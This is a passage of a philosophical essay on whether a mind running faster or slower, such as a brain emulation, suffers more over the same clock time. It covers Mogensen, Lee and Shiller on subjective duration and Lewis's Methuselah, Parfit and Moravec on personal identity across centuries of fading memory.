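so that the moment 0.3 seconds into the short pain goes with the moment 0.6 seconds into the long one. No moment is left over in either, because a continuous stretch of time has infinitely many instants. Each moment feels exactly like its partner, so by this definition the two pains are indistinguishable. But the two-second pain is surely worse, since it consists of everything in the one-second pain and then another second of the same. Experiences can therefore be indistinguishable in this sense and still differ in how bad they are.

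The example works only if the mind's experience is continuous. If a simulation advances in steps, as the cortex benchmark does, a two-second pain has twice as many steps as a one-second pain, so their steps can't be paired one to one. The runs of Simone's life all have the same number of steps, so their steps could still be paired. Mogensen could reply that continuous minds seem possible, and that a principle about what makes pain bad should cover them too.

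A more basic difference between the two cases is whether the longer pain involves more brain activity. At ordinary speed, a two-second pain involves twice as much as a one-second pain, so people who count subjective time agree that it is worse. They would deny that a one-second pain becomes worse when the same activity is slowed to take two seconds. Mogensen's example defeats the argument from what Simone can notice, but it doesn't affect the argument that the same brain activity produces the same amount of pain.

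### What a list of steps leaves out

A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Its description specifies the order of its configurations, but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this kind, it seems to follow that how long the computation takes can't affect the mind or how good its life is.

Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to treat this well-known gap in the model as a discovery about minds. Similarly, a printed score with no tempo marking doesn't show that tempo is irrelevant to the music. Critics such as Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port have long objected that Turing machines leave out the fact that thinking happens in real time. Defenders of computational theories usually reply that they can add assumptions about how long the brain takes for each step. Both sides therefore agree that the bare model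 is incomplete, and Mogensen expects any model of consciousness that leaves out time to be incomplete too.

The argument doesn't depend on computers, though. Imagine two physically identical brains that go through the same events in the same order, except that everything in one of them, including signaling between neurons, happens twice as fast. Both brains have a headache, which lasts an hour in the slow one and half an hour in the fast one. Both have the same thoughts about it and complain in the same words. It is hard to see what would make the slow brain's headache twice as bad.

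Mogensen's objection still partly applies, because a list of brain events leaves out time just as a list of computing steps does. A complete theory of consciousness would have to explain when an experience happens and how long it takes. But even if the theory needs time to explain those facts, it might not need time to explain how bad the experience is.

A better reply for his side is that a difference can matter without affecting anybody's thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman themselves hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, although neither run can detect the other. If an extra copy can add pain without anybody noticing the addition from the inside, perhaps an extra half-hour can too. Bostrom and Shulman could answer that a second copy involves a second set of brain events, whereas slowing a brain down adds no events. The disagreement is then about whether to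 measure the amount of pain by brain activity or by how long somebody is in pain.

The theory of relativity doesn't provide a real example of the two brains. A twin on a very fast spaceship ages less than the one on Earth, but the spaceship's clock slows down along with the twin's brain. Mogensen measures a pain by a clock that travels with the sufferer, so he and his opponents would agree about how long a headache on the spaceship lasted.

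### A few minutes in the arcade

*The Subject in Subjective Time* compares three games in an imaginary arcade, each of which takes a few minutes. In the first, the player lives through several decades, with a family and a career. In the second, the player experiences an ordinary few minutes that are on average just as pleasant. The third gives the player an ordinary few minutes and false memories of decades. The first game seems to matter far more than either of the others. Memories of decades can't explain the difference, because the player of the third game seems to remember decades too.

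This is good evidence that most people care about something other than clock time and belief. It is weaker evidence that they care about duration, because the decades also contain a marriage, friendships and many different events, which a person might value for their own sake. Constant pain is a cleaner test. The thesis offers a choice between a second of agony and half a second of the same agony that the victim experiences as a million years. The half-second is better by the clock, but the author refuses to choose it, while admitting that no principle fully explains why.

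This may be the hardest consequence for anyone who relies on clock time alone. In half a second, the victim goes through a million years' worth of begging for it to stop. Even if people have only a hazy idea of what they are imagining here, as Mogensen could fairly say, it would take a very good theory to show that this suffering hardly matters.

### Racing thoughts beside a pain

Mogensen also asks what felt duration consists of, and then whether we should care about that. He begins with Arstila and Phillips's theory that time seems to slow down when people's thoughts speed up relative to the events they perceive.

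Mogensen argues that if this is all felt duration is, it makes no difference in itself to how bad a pain is. Suppose two people burn a finger and feel equally intense pain for a minute, but one of them has more thoughts and memories during that minute. Her minute may feel longer, but it would be odd to say that she was worse off just because she had more thoughts. Faster thinking could make the pain worse indirectly, if she used the extra thoughts to dwell on it or imagine it getting worse, but Mogensen would count that as a change in intensity.

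One could object that any theory of this kind makes its subject sound unimportant. Pain also sounds unimportant when described as signals in nerve cells, but nobody concludes that it doesn't matter. Mogensen replies that it is controversial whether pain is only nerve signals, and that we know from our own experience how pain feels. Arstila and Phillips's theory is already about conscious thoughts, which we also know from experience, so he thinks our lack of concern about their speed is better evidence that their speed doesn't matter.

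*The Subject in Subjective Time* argues that whether a faster mind's pain lasts longer depends on which thoughts speed up. If only some do, the person experiences a racing mind. If more and more of them sped up, at some point the world would seem to go into slow motion instead. The thesis proposes that the thoughts speeding up at that point are part of whoever is having the experience, and that they are the ones that count toward how long it lasts.

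The objection is stronger for an emulation, because Moravec's control makes all of the patient's brain activity a thousand times faster, including the activity that produces pain. In Mogensen's example, the thoughts speed up but the burn proceeds at its usual pace. Someone can agree that racing thoughts don't make a burn worse and still think that 1,000 times as much pain activity makes the pain worse.

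Even in ordinary life, pain makes time drag, and people say it flies when they enjoy themselves. Some philosophers, such as Jamie Mayerfeld, hold that an hour of intense happiness can't make up for an hour of equally intense suffering. Mogensen notes that if felt duration counted, it would neatly explain this view, because the hour of suffering would be longer in the way that matters. He still rejects the explanation, for lack of a theory that explains why felt duration should matter.

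### Moments with gaps between them

Mogensen tests one other theory, Merino-Rajme's, in which a period feels longer the more separate moments of experience it contains. The evidence for such moments includes the alpha rhythm and an illusion in which people sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards in steady light. Wagon wheels appear to do the same on film when the camera catches each turn just before it is complete.

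Mogensen argues that even if pain comes in separate moments, it isn't obvious that more moments mean more pain. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and this rule gives absurd results for it. If we count each unbroken stretch of experience as one moment, eight hours of pain are no worse than one second. If we count every instant, both pains contain infinitely many and again come out equal. So something else has to explain why more moments would be worse.

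One explanation is that a mind with shorter moments experiences pain in more detail. Imagine a pain that switches rapidly between intensities of 8 and 2. A mind with long moments may blur these into a steady 5. Some philosophers think that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. If badness is the square of intensity, the total is 25 + 25 = 50 for two blurred moments and 64 + 4 = 68 for two detailed ones. Mogensen calls the blurring pure conjecture, and the explanation doesn't work for a steady pain, which has no changes to blur. It wouldn't work for a wholly simulated pain either, because the emulation's pain would have the same ups and downs at every speed.

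The other explanation is that people are briefly unconscious between moments, without noticing. If each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and the gap after it lasts y, the share of time that contains pain is

x / (x + y)

Suppose that when time seems to slow down, the moments stay the same length but come closer together. The gaps shrink, and more of each second contains pain. That would be worse for the sufferer, but the increase has a limit, because once the gaps have gone there is no room for more. The share has then risen to 1, which is larger than before by a factor of

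(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

If each moment of pain lasts 25 milliseconds and each gap 75, to use invented values, the person has ten moments a second, or a quarter of a second of pain. At most 40 moments fit into a second, so the pain can become at most four times as bad. If the moments and gaps are the same length, as in the thesis's example, it can only double. For the pain to become 1,000 times as bad, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the moments, and people would be conscious for less than a minute and a half of each day.

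Even this limited increase depends on the moments keeping their length, and Mogensen says there is no particular reason to assume they would. In an emulation, they would presumably shorten. If it ran 1,000 times faster, the 25-millisecond moments would last 25 microseconds and the gaps 75 microseconds, so pain would still fill a quarter of the time. The table uses these invented values to compare one month of constant pain in an ordinary person with one month in the patient on "fast".

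| What counts | Ordinary person | Patient on "fast" | Patient's pain compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 1 month | 1 month | the same |
| Simulated time | 1 month | 83 years | 1,000 times |
| Conscious clock time, if moments keep their length | about a week | 1 month | 4 times |
| Conscious clock time, if moments shrink with speed | about a week | about a week | the same |
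| Number of moments, if they shrink with speed | 26 million | 26 billion | 1,000 times |

The version with gaps is a version of the clock view, as Mogensen admits. The pain is worse because it fills more ordinary time. *The Subject in Subjective Time* mentions a way round the limit, which it credits to Michael St. Jules. If moments have no length, any number of them can fit into a second, and one would have to count them. The thesis considers this unlikely, and the proposal brings back the problem of how to count the experiences of a continuous mind.

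### An hour of pain at double speed

Lee's *Subjective Duration* (2013) is harder to place on either side. He asks readers to choose between two hour-long sessions of pain, equally intense throughout. During one of them, all the processing in their brains would run at twice its normal speed. Lee thinks the common-sense choice is the session at normal speed, because the accelerated hour would feel like two.

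He contrasts this with the way psychologists and economists such as Daniel Kahneman add up pain. They take its intensity i at each moment and integrate it over clock time:

total pain = ∫ i(t) dt

Pain at a constant intensity of 6 totals 6 over one hour and 12 over two. Integrating over clock time also gives 6 for the accelerated hour. Lee thinks that most people, on reflection, would integrate over subjective time and get 12.

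But Lee then argues that experience has no subjective length of the kind this requires, one that is part of how the experience feels. One piece of evidence comes from an illusion in which an odd picture or sound in a series of identical ones seems to last longer. If the whole stream of experience had stretched, a light flickering at the same time should appear to flicker more slowly. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman tested this with an odd sound, and the light's apparent flicker rate didn't change.

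Lee concludes that the closest thing to an experience's subjective length is how long it seems, in retrospect, to have lasted. He illustrates this with two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly. Five minutes of pain may seem longer in retrospect to Slowly than to Quickly, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

How bad a pain seems in retrospect is a poor measure of how bad it was. *The Subject in Subjective Time* gives the example of a surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic and offers one drug that prevents the patient from moving and another that erases all memory of the operation. Few people would find this reassuring, even though they would remember no pain. Lee accepts that his view makes it difficult to measure amounts of pain at all and may mean giving up some very plausible beliefs about them.

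Lee's argument is a weaker objection to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle than it may seem. The illusion shows that time can stretch for one sense without stretching for the others, while an emulation's senses all speed up together. More importantly, simulated time is an amount of brain activity that an engineer could read off the computer, so it doesn't depend on experience containing its own measure of time. Someone could agree with Lee that an hour has no built-in felt length and still hold that two hours' worth of pain activity is twice as bad as one hour's worth. But they would have to explain why the amount of activity matters without appealing to how long the pain feels.

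### A pain paused for a thousand years

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* repeats the philosopher Derek Shiller's question about what happens if somebody pauses a computation for 1,000 years halfway through an experience. Either the experience stretches over the 1,000 years or the subject feels nothing during the pause.

For people who count subjective time, the pause adds nothing to the pain, because a paused program performs no steps. People who count clock time can't simply say that the pain lasted 1,000 years, because that would mean a computer was in pain for centuries while switched off. They can say that the subject is unconscious during the pause, like someone under a general anaesthetic, and that unconscious time doesn't count.

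But an ordinary processor also pauses, billions of times a second. After each tick of its clock, the transistors switch, settle, and then sit idle until the next tick. Suppose they need half a nanosecond to settle. At a billion ticks a second, they sit idle for the remaining half nanosecond. If an engineer lowers the rate to a million ticks a second, they still settle in half a nanosecond, then sit idle for 999.5 nanoseconds. Simone's life takes 1,000 times as long to run, but all the extra time is idle. If idle time doesn't count, the slow run contains no more pain than the fast one, and the clock view has the same implication as the opposing views for this kind of slowing. Mogensen mentions in a note that if consciousness has gaps, one might deny that Simone's experiences take up different amounts of clock time in the different runs.

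The two views still differ on analogue machines such as the Heidelberg chips, where the voltages change continuously. Slowing such a circuit stretches the activity itself, so on the clock view, the slower run would be worse. This has the strange implication that how morally bad a toothache is would depend on whether an engineer had slowed the emulation by making its components respond more slowly or by pausing them.

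Very slow computations are also a problem for people who measure pain in subjective time. Shiller imagines a computer that sits motionless for centuries between steps. If each simulated second takes 10,000 steps and the computer performs one step every 1,000 years, a single second of pain would take ten million years. If only the steps matter, this is exactly as bad as an ordinary second of pain, yet it is hard to say in which century the pain occurs. One possible answer is that the pain belongs to the whole series of steps, as a melody belongs to a whole series of notes. Another is that a computation this slow produces no experience.

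*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* suggests treating the timing of the steps as part of the computation. A program with the wrong timing would be a different program and might not have the same experience. If only relative timing matters, so that each step has to take the right share of the total, all the runs of Simone's life still count as the same program. If each step has to take as many milliseconds as it does in a brain, the patient's experiences might change or stop when the control moves to "fast". No evidence from brains supports the second requirement, since no one has ever run a whole brain at another speed.

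### Who gets the painkiller first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a fast AI in pain should get help before a human in equal pain. If the AI runs 1,000 times faster than the human and both wait ten minutes by the clock, the AI is in pain for almost a week of subjective time.

A doctor who found Mogensen's doubts convincing might think there was only a 10 per cent chance that simulated time is what counts, and a 90 per cent chance that clock time does. If a minute of the human's pain counts as 1 on either view, the expected weight of a minute of the AI's pain is

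0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9

So even a doctor who mostly rejects subjective time would help the AI first, by a wide margin. But the result depends on using the human's pain as the unit. If a minute of the AI's pain counts as 1 on either view, the expected weight of the human's minute is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9001

and the AI's pain is only about 11 per cent more urgent. Human pain is the more natural unit, since it is the only kind the doctor has felt, but the calculation itself gives no reason to prefer it. The AI comes first either way, provided that it really is in pain and that the painkiller works equally well on both.

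Speed is also most likely to matter for pain. If a good life consists partly of getting what one wants, speed is less likely to matter for that part, because many wants are about the outside world. A fast father who wants his daughter to recover from an illness doesn't gain 1,000 times as much as a slow father when she does. But some philosophers think that fulfilling a desire is worth more the longer a person has held it. They would still have to decide whether, after a month on "fast", the father has wanted her to recover for a month or for 83 years.

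## Lewis's Methuselah: whether one person survives centuries of fading memory

A father who has wanted the same thing for 83 years is presumably still the same father, but after a few more weeks on "fast", even that is doubtful. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis described a man who becomes a different person just by living long enough. Lewis named him Methuselah, after the biblical figure who dies at 969.

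At 100, Lewis's Methuselah still remembers his childhood. At 150 he has hardly any memories from before he was 20, and when he dies he has hardly any from before he was 839. His opinions, character and ambitions also fade, so that by 220 almost nothing remains of the man he was at 90. Lewis thought that a theory of personal identity should make it literally true that Methuselah becomes a different person after about 150 years. For simplicity, he assumed that two moments in this life are psychologically linked if they are no more than 137 years apart, and not linked at all otherwise.

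In a mind running 1,000 times faster, 137 subjective years pass in 50 calendar days, and Methuselah's whole life passes in 354. The table applies Lewis's 137-year limit to a patient who was 40 at the operation.

| External time on "fast" | Patient's age | Earliest age with links to the present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 123 | birth |
| 50 days | 177 | 40, the day of the operation |
| 100 days | 314 | 177 |
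| 1 year | 1,040 | 903 |

So Moravec's month falls just within the limit. The patient starts to lose touch with early childhood about five days later.

The conversion assumes that the 137 years are years of the patient's own life rather than calendar years. The philosopher Cody Gilmore explains that Lewis drew a similar distinction between external time and a time traveller's "personal time", which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. Roy Sorensen has argued that personal time is what matters when we ask how bad death is or how good immortality would be. A watch on the patient's robot wrist would show only 50 days, but Lewis's fuller definition also mentions how memories build up over a life. The patient gains and loses memories 1,000 times faster than other people, so it is right to convert 137 years of the patient's life to 50 calendar days.

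### Links and chains

The puzzle is older than Lewis. John Locke held that a person is whoever remembers their past from the inside. In 1785 Thomas Reid replied with the story of a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

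Derek Parfit's *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* defines the terms philosophers now use for this. A direct psychological connection holds between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness means having such connections, and it comes in degrees because they can be many or few, strong or weak. Continuity is an overlapping chain in which each link contains enough direct connections. Similarly, a rope can be 100 metres long without containing a single fibre of that length. Continuity has no degrees, because a chain of the required strength either exists or doesn't.

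By Lewis's figures, the patient on day 60 has no direct connections with the 40-year-old who had the operation. But the patient on day 60 has many with the patient on day 30, who had many with the 40-year-old. Whether the 40-year-old has survived therefore depends on whether a chain of connections is enough. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), the standard psychological theory accepts the chain, so a future person can be you without any direct connection with you. Lewis, however, required direct connections.

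### A crowd in one body

Lewis thought of a person as a series of stages, each a short stretch of a life. *Homunculi are people too!*, by Gilmore, quotes his definition of a person as a "maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages", where R is the psychological relation that matters in survival. Every stage must have this relation to every other, and the series must include every stage that has it to all the rest. The second condition excludes what *Lewis* (2001), a university handout on his paper, calls junk. For example, the stages from all your Tuesdays have the right relation to one another, but they don't make up a person on their own.

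An ordinary 80-year life contains one person under this definition, but Methuselah's contains many, because the years from birth to 137 make up one person, those from 1 to 138 another, and so on. If we count a new person starting each day, his life contains about 304,000 overlapping people, and about 50,000 of them share any given day in the middle of it. Lewis counted infinitely many, since a 137-year stretch can begin at any instant.

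Lewis made this easier to accept by comparing people to roads. Two roads may share a stretch of tarmac before they fork, and a pedestrian who crosses there crosses only one road. Similarly, when Methuselah spends his 300th birthday alone, all the persons in the room share one present stage, so for everyday purposes we count one person. *All the World's a Stage* proposes a simpler count, on which people are the stages themselves, so the one stage in the room is one person. This still leaves the original problem of which later stages count as that person's future.

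Having so many overlapping people also makes it hard to say what the patient hopes for. Suppose the patient thinks "let me survive" on day 60. The patient's stage at that moment belongs to one person whose 137 years end that night and to another whose 137 years began that morning. Parfit raised this kind of difficulty about people who divide in two. If one of two overlapping people ends and the other lives on, the first hasn't got what he wanted, because the survivor is someone else.

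Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that people who share a stage share its thoughts, so the wish to survive can't be on behalf of only one of them. It could mean either "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Lewis thought the ordinary wish to live is mainly the first, weaker wish. The patient gets that wish every day, although the stronger one never comes true.

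This is consistent, but Lewis's own comparison with trains suggests a simpler answer. He says a train is the longest series of carriages joined by a chain of couplings. The first and last carriages belong to the same train although no coupling joins them directly. He was making a different point, but if people were like trains in this respect, Methuselah would be one person all his life.

### One person, several selves

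Parfit notes that people who say Methuselah will be a different person may mean only that he will have changed a great deal, or that he will no longer exist and somebody else will. Parfit thinks the second would require a break in the chain. By that standard, the patient is still the same person after a thousand years, or after a million.

But Parfit doesn't think this should comfort the patient much. He argues that we have reason to care about psychological continuity and connectedness in survival rather than identity, and connectedness weakens even within an ordinary life. He suggests describing a long life as a series of selves, with the speaker free to decide where one ends and the next begins. The present self may then have reason to care less about a distant future self, because that self will share few of its hopes, loves and ideals.

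Suppose that on the day of the operation the patient takes out a loan due in 60 days, which a bank would consider short. The person who has to repay it will be 204 years old and, by Lewis's figures, will share nothing with the borrower. Parfit thinks that giving such a distant self less weight can't be irrational, but that it may be morally questionable, since later selves have no say in what earlier ones decide for them.

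Identity might instead depend on whatever keeps the mind running. According to Parfit, John Perry thought that someone with the same brain is the same person, even if no psychological continuity remains. For an emulation, the equivalent of the same brain would be a program that has never stopped, and the patient has one. But Perry and Parfit agreed that without the psychological relations, the person would have lost what matters in survival.

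Perry also denied that a replica of someone is that person, so he might have said that the patient never left the operating table. Parfit thought this disagreement was trivial, because he and Perry agreed that replication is as good as survival. London Review of Books' *Is R2-D2 a person?* associates another view, animalism, with Paul Snowdon and Eric Olson. Animalists hold that you last as long as the living human animal does, so they would count Methuselah as one person for 969 years and say that the patient died during the operation.

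### What perfect recall would keep

New memories crowd out Methuselah's old ones, and Moravec's larger memory would prevent that. But Methuselah also loses his ambitions and his character, and storage doesn't bring those back. If w is the share of connectedness that depends on memory, then

connectedness = w × (memories kept) + (1 − w) × (character and aims kept)

with each quantity between 0 and 1. A patient who remembers everything but has changed in every other way scores w. If a person needs a score of at least one half to stay the same person, perfect recall is enough when w is 0.6 and not when it is 0.4. These numbers are invented, and no experiment can find the true w, but it is possible to find out what people care about.

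Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols did this in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They asked 248 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or motor neurone disease how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Relatives reported the greatest change in frontotemporal dementia, which often alters how people treat others. Moral change mattered far more to their judgments than memory loss did. The relatives may have meant only that the patient had changed, which is the first of Parfit's two meanings, but their answers still suggest a low value of w.

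Parfit's *Later Selves and Moral Principles* (1973) describes a man whose ideals change while his memory stays intact. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her that the man who asks will not be him. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He remembers the promise clearly, but she may still feel that revoking the document would betray the man she married.

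Character can change a lot within one lifetime. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Mathew Harris and colleagues traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them at 14 on traits such as self-confidence and perseverance. Sixty-three years later, each participant and someone who knew them well rated the participant on the same traits. The early ratings barely predicted the later ones. The study probably overstates the change, because teachers may notice different things from friends and people change fast in their teens. Even so, the patient would live through those 63 years in only 23 days, and Lewis's figure of 137 years may be too high for character.

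Memory and character aren't entirely separate. Someone who clearly remembers why they once believed something is better able to keep believing it. The inflexibility that Hanson expects in old emulations would also help them stay connected with their past.

Henry Molaison, whose amnesia spared many memories from his youth, is the extreme case. If an emulation of him ran for a thousand simulated years, with no ageing and nothing new to overwrite the old memories, it would probably end with much the same memories and character it started with. By Lewis's definition, Molaison would be one person throughout, while almost anyone who learned during that time would not.

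### Looking it up

A patient who can't remember everything could keep a record and consult it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a record can count as part of someone's memory. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers think he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as other people believe it before they recall the address.

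That may be right about addresses, but it doesn't give the patient the kind of connection Lewis wanted. According to Gustafsson, one standard example of a direct connection is an experience memory, in which a person remembers an event as they lived through it. On day 60, the patient could watch a recording of their wedding and learn who was there and what everyone said, but a stranger could learn just as much from it.

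A better record would be the memory itself. Suppose an engineer copies the trace of the wedding from the simulated synapses to a disk and puts it back whenever the patient wants it. The patient then remembers the wedding from the inside, and the wedding caused the memory. Parfit at first required memories to have their normal cause, which is a persisting brain, but he later saw grounds for accepting any reliable cause, which should include a good disk.

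We say that people remember their wedding even when they aren't thinking about it, because they could recall it. The patient can also recall a trace stored on the disk, but during the months it stays there, it has no effect until the patient retrieves it. An ordinary memory can come back uninvited, and it can affect how someone treats their spouse without coming to mind at all. A patient with 900 years of archived memories would therefore behave, most of the time, like one who had lost them. The archive keeps the connections available, but the early self has little influence on the later one.

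Lewis discusses a kind of survival insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, in which somebody records your mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a blank brain. Moravec expects emulations to be backed up in much the same way, and says that a recent backup would save most of you. For a mind running a thousand times faster, yesterday's backup is 2.7 subjective years out of date. By Lewis's limit, a 50-day-old backup holds somebody who is just past being mentally connected to the person who died.

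From the 40-year-old's point of view, the reverse is true. A backup made on the day of the operation and restored on day 60 would be far more like the 40-year-old than the patient who had been running all that time. A person who cared only about staying connected to their earlier self would do better to remain on the disk, even though they would live none of their long life while there.

### Other people's memories

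Moravec expects that minds will be able to merge their memories, each labeled with the body it happened in. Other people will often have better skills and knowledge than the patient, and Moravec thinks the temptation to substitute them for the patient's own will be overwhelming. He doesn't expect the patient to keep old memories for their own sake. In the long run, he expects the patient to remember mostly other people's experiences, while the patient's own memories spread through the population.

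Parfit notes that, as things are, the relation that matters in survival doesn't hold between different people. Both he and Lewis could take that for granted, but here it would no longer be true. Once the patient has your memory of your wedding, and your wedding caused it, the patient is directly connected to you. With enough of these connections, Lewis's definition might pick out people whose stages are spread over several bodies. The label would tell the patient whose wedding it was, but it wouldn't make the memory less vivid.

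Trading parts of minds fits in one way with pattern identity, Moravec's view that a person is a pattern and a process rather than a particular body. Someone can copy part of one pattern into another, which nobody can do with a soul. But if a person is a pattern, it matters how much of the pattern can change. Moravec compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it. Changing it to "I am not peanut butter" makes it a different message. By the same reasoning, a mind that has replaced most of its contents looks very much like a different person.

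His treatment of copies makes the difficulty worse. He says that two copies of a person are still one person when the copy is made, so deleting one immediately kills nobody. If both live separately for a year, they become different people, and destroying either is murder. On "fast" that year takes less than nine hours, so by his account deleting a copy of a patient made in the morning would be murder by the evening.

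But each copy has also diverged from the original during that year. If a year's divergence makes the copies different people, it is hard to see why it doesn't also make each of them a different person from the one who entered the copier. Moravec could answer that an unbroken process links each copy to the original, but that is true of both copies, so the process can't explain why they are two people. He needs the pattern to tell the copies apart and the process to keep one person the same over time, and he never says which takes priority when they conflict.

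Parfit's approach would help Moravec, who at times comes close to it. When he says that losing the time since the last backup is a small loss, he treats survival as depending on how much of the person remains. On that view, the patient who has traded away nine-tenths of their memories has survived a little, and there may be no further fact about whether they are "really" the same person.

### The price of a long life

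The obvious objection is that the patient wanted to live for a thousand years, but someone else did so instead. This objection is especially strong against Moravec because he introduces the operation by asking whether "you and I, personally" can share in the machines' future, and looks for a way to do so "without loss of personal identity". A few pages later, he expects life, death and identity to lose their present meaning.

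Moravec replies in the 1986 paper that nobody could have what the complaint demands. Competitors keep improving, so anyone who wants to survive must change, often in ways they wouldn't have chosen. An immortal can only hope for "a limited continuity over the short run". Death is mainly a more abrupt version of this change, and all development can be seen as small deaths and births. He even says that in the very long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with transcriptions of us.

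The last remark is a large concession, because the patient had the operation in order to make such a difference. The comparison with death also goes too far. Somebody who dies tonight leaves nobody to finish tomorrow's work or remember today's conversation, whereas on every day of the fast year, there will be someone the next day who remembers it and wants most of the same things. A 40-year-old could reasonably want a long series of such days, even knowing that the person at the end of it will be a stranger.

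Moravec has a stronger case about change in general, which people already accept in an ordinary life, as Williams's critics pointed out. But a person can change without trading memories. Competition might push the patient to trade, as Moravec expects, yet a patient with enough money and no rivals could refuse every trade and change only as fast as experience required. Moravec adds that dissolving into the common pool is reversible in the short run, presumably because others could still return the pieces. However, whoever remained of the patient might not want them back.

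How gradual the change seems also depends on the observer's speed. For the patient, the connection to the day of the operation takes 137 years to fade, longer than anyone has ever lived. For his wife, living at ordinary speed, only fifty days pass. By then her husband could be 177 in subjective years and have to look up her name.
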